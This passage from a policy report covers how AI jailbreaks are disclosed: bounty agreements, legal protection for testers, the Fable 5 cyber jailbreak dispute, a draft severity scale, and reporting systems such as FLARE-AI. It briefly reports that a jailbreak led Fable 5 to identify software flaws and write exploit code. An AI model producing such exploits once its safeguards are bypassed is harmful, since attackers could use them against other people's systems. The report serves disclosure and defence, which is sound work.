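| Model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats across many questions | Up to $35,000 | Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement |
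| Cyber jailbreak program | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | No agreement; researchers may publish after coordinating the timing |
| Email address | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | None stated | No specific terms |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants disclose that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. The company grades submissions by an internal rubric. OpenAI's equivalent confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

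They accept that publishing a jailbreak before a fix could be dangerous, but object mainly that these agreements have no end date. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The public and policymakers can't find out how often researchers break these models or how quickly developers respond. Some researchers avoid the agreements by posting jailbreaks on social media, which gives developers no warning.

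Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the cyber program's more open terms to political pressure, because the US government had just intervened over Fable 5. Another possible reason is that instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed, but that would justify keeping the instructions secret, not the jailbreak's existence. Their proposed agreement would keep harmful replies and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

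Their claim that anyone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak is slightly too strong. Anthropic's general bounty policy from May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them. An independent bounty program, 0DIN, also handles jailbreaks and prompt injections. Neither option guarantees that a developer will act, and Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows that an email address for reports may be of little use.

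Testers with close ties to developers have trouble too. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. One possible reason is fear of lawsuits, since a record that a company knew of a danger could later help prove negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper present no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason.

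### Legal protection for researchers

Testing for jailbreaks usually violates a company's usage policy, because the tester has to request things the policy forbids. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

A year later, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors were still calling for better protection in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). They also asked for standard reports and a shared system for coordinating them. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, also supports stronger legal protection, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

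In its general bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it judges to be in good faith. However, it doesn't mention account suspensions in that clause, and the program excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that such exclusions are common, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak can't be sure of protection.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

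The dispute over Fable 5 began when the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic had released the model on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organizations. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model became available again the next day.

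People disagreed about whether the jailbreak mattered. It had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS, a Washington think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. During the dispute, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

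Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. She called the behavior "the model working as intended" for defense, according to an excerpt from *The Atlantic* posted by Willison (2026).

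Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic describes four scores that add up to an overall level:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
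- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it

The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is automatically level 0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix is possible, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain is another name for marginal uplift. If the toy shop has put "marmalade" on a poster in its window, a customer gains nothing by tricking the assistant into saying it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because ordinary scanners already detect it.

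The score therefore depends on what other tools can do, and those tools keep improving. If several developers' models help with the same attack, each developer can argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to similar reasoning about publishing research.

Discoverability also makes the score depend on whether the researcher makes the jailbreak public. A difficult jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum. This makes sense as a guide to urgency, but it could give a company a reason to respond more slowly to researchers who don't publish their findings.

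The Amazon jailbreak would probably score at or near zero under these rules, which would support Anthropic's side of the dispute. The comparison with other models also came from Anthropic's own tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want standards bodies to turn such efforts into a single standard that no company controls. They also want developers to publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert.

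### Sending one report to everyone affected

Even with a shared scale, the student would still have to contact five organizations. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released on July 1, 2026, is meant to reduce that work. Its designers reviewed 12 existing reporting forms and proposals, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents the system as a way to connect rather than replace them.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws in AI systems. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the problem. It then suggests which developers, security organizations and public databases should receive the report. The person reporting chooses among them and can download a machine-readable copy. FLARE-AI doesn't accept child sexual abuse material and directs people to the proper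 authorities instead.

Most of the automatic delivery didn't work yet at launch. Only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports, so the student might still have to send most of them herself. One connection is to CERT/CC, whose experts, Carnegie Mellon University says, will review these reports and, where justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number, the standard public label for a software vulnerability.

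Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as a first step toward an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. The clearinghouse would check the identity of people submitting jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After giving developers a limited time to make fixes, it would help the researcher publish and would pay a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish figures on how often each model is jailbroken and how long fixes take.

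A clearinghouse would need developers to cooperate, and those figures could embarrass them. Its large collection of working jailbreaks would also make it a target for theft. But the leading developers already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use that agreement more and to reveal how much they use it.

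In August 2026, NVIDIA and the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which covers what happens after an attack. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) describes it as a framework for reporting breaches, analyzing them together and recommending a response.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict who receives a tool. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013, its members extended it to cover "intrusion software," meaning software for breaking into computers. Researchers, bounty platforms and large technology companies objected that the rules would obstruct routine work, such as telling a colleague abroad about a vulnerability. The United States declined to adopt the original version, and the members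 narrowed the rules to allow legitimate security work. EU Regulation 2021/821 also covers exports of intrusion software and has drawn similar criticism.

Happe and colleagues, who recount this history, mention no case in which either set of rules was applied to a tool that tests language models. It isn't clear that the rules would cover such a tool. A program that gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer doesn't break into a computer, although one that makes an agent send out private files comes closer to doing so. The American order on Fable 5 used export controls in response to a jailbreak, but it restricted the model the Amazon researchers had tested, not their method.
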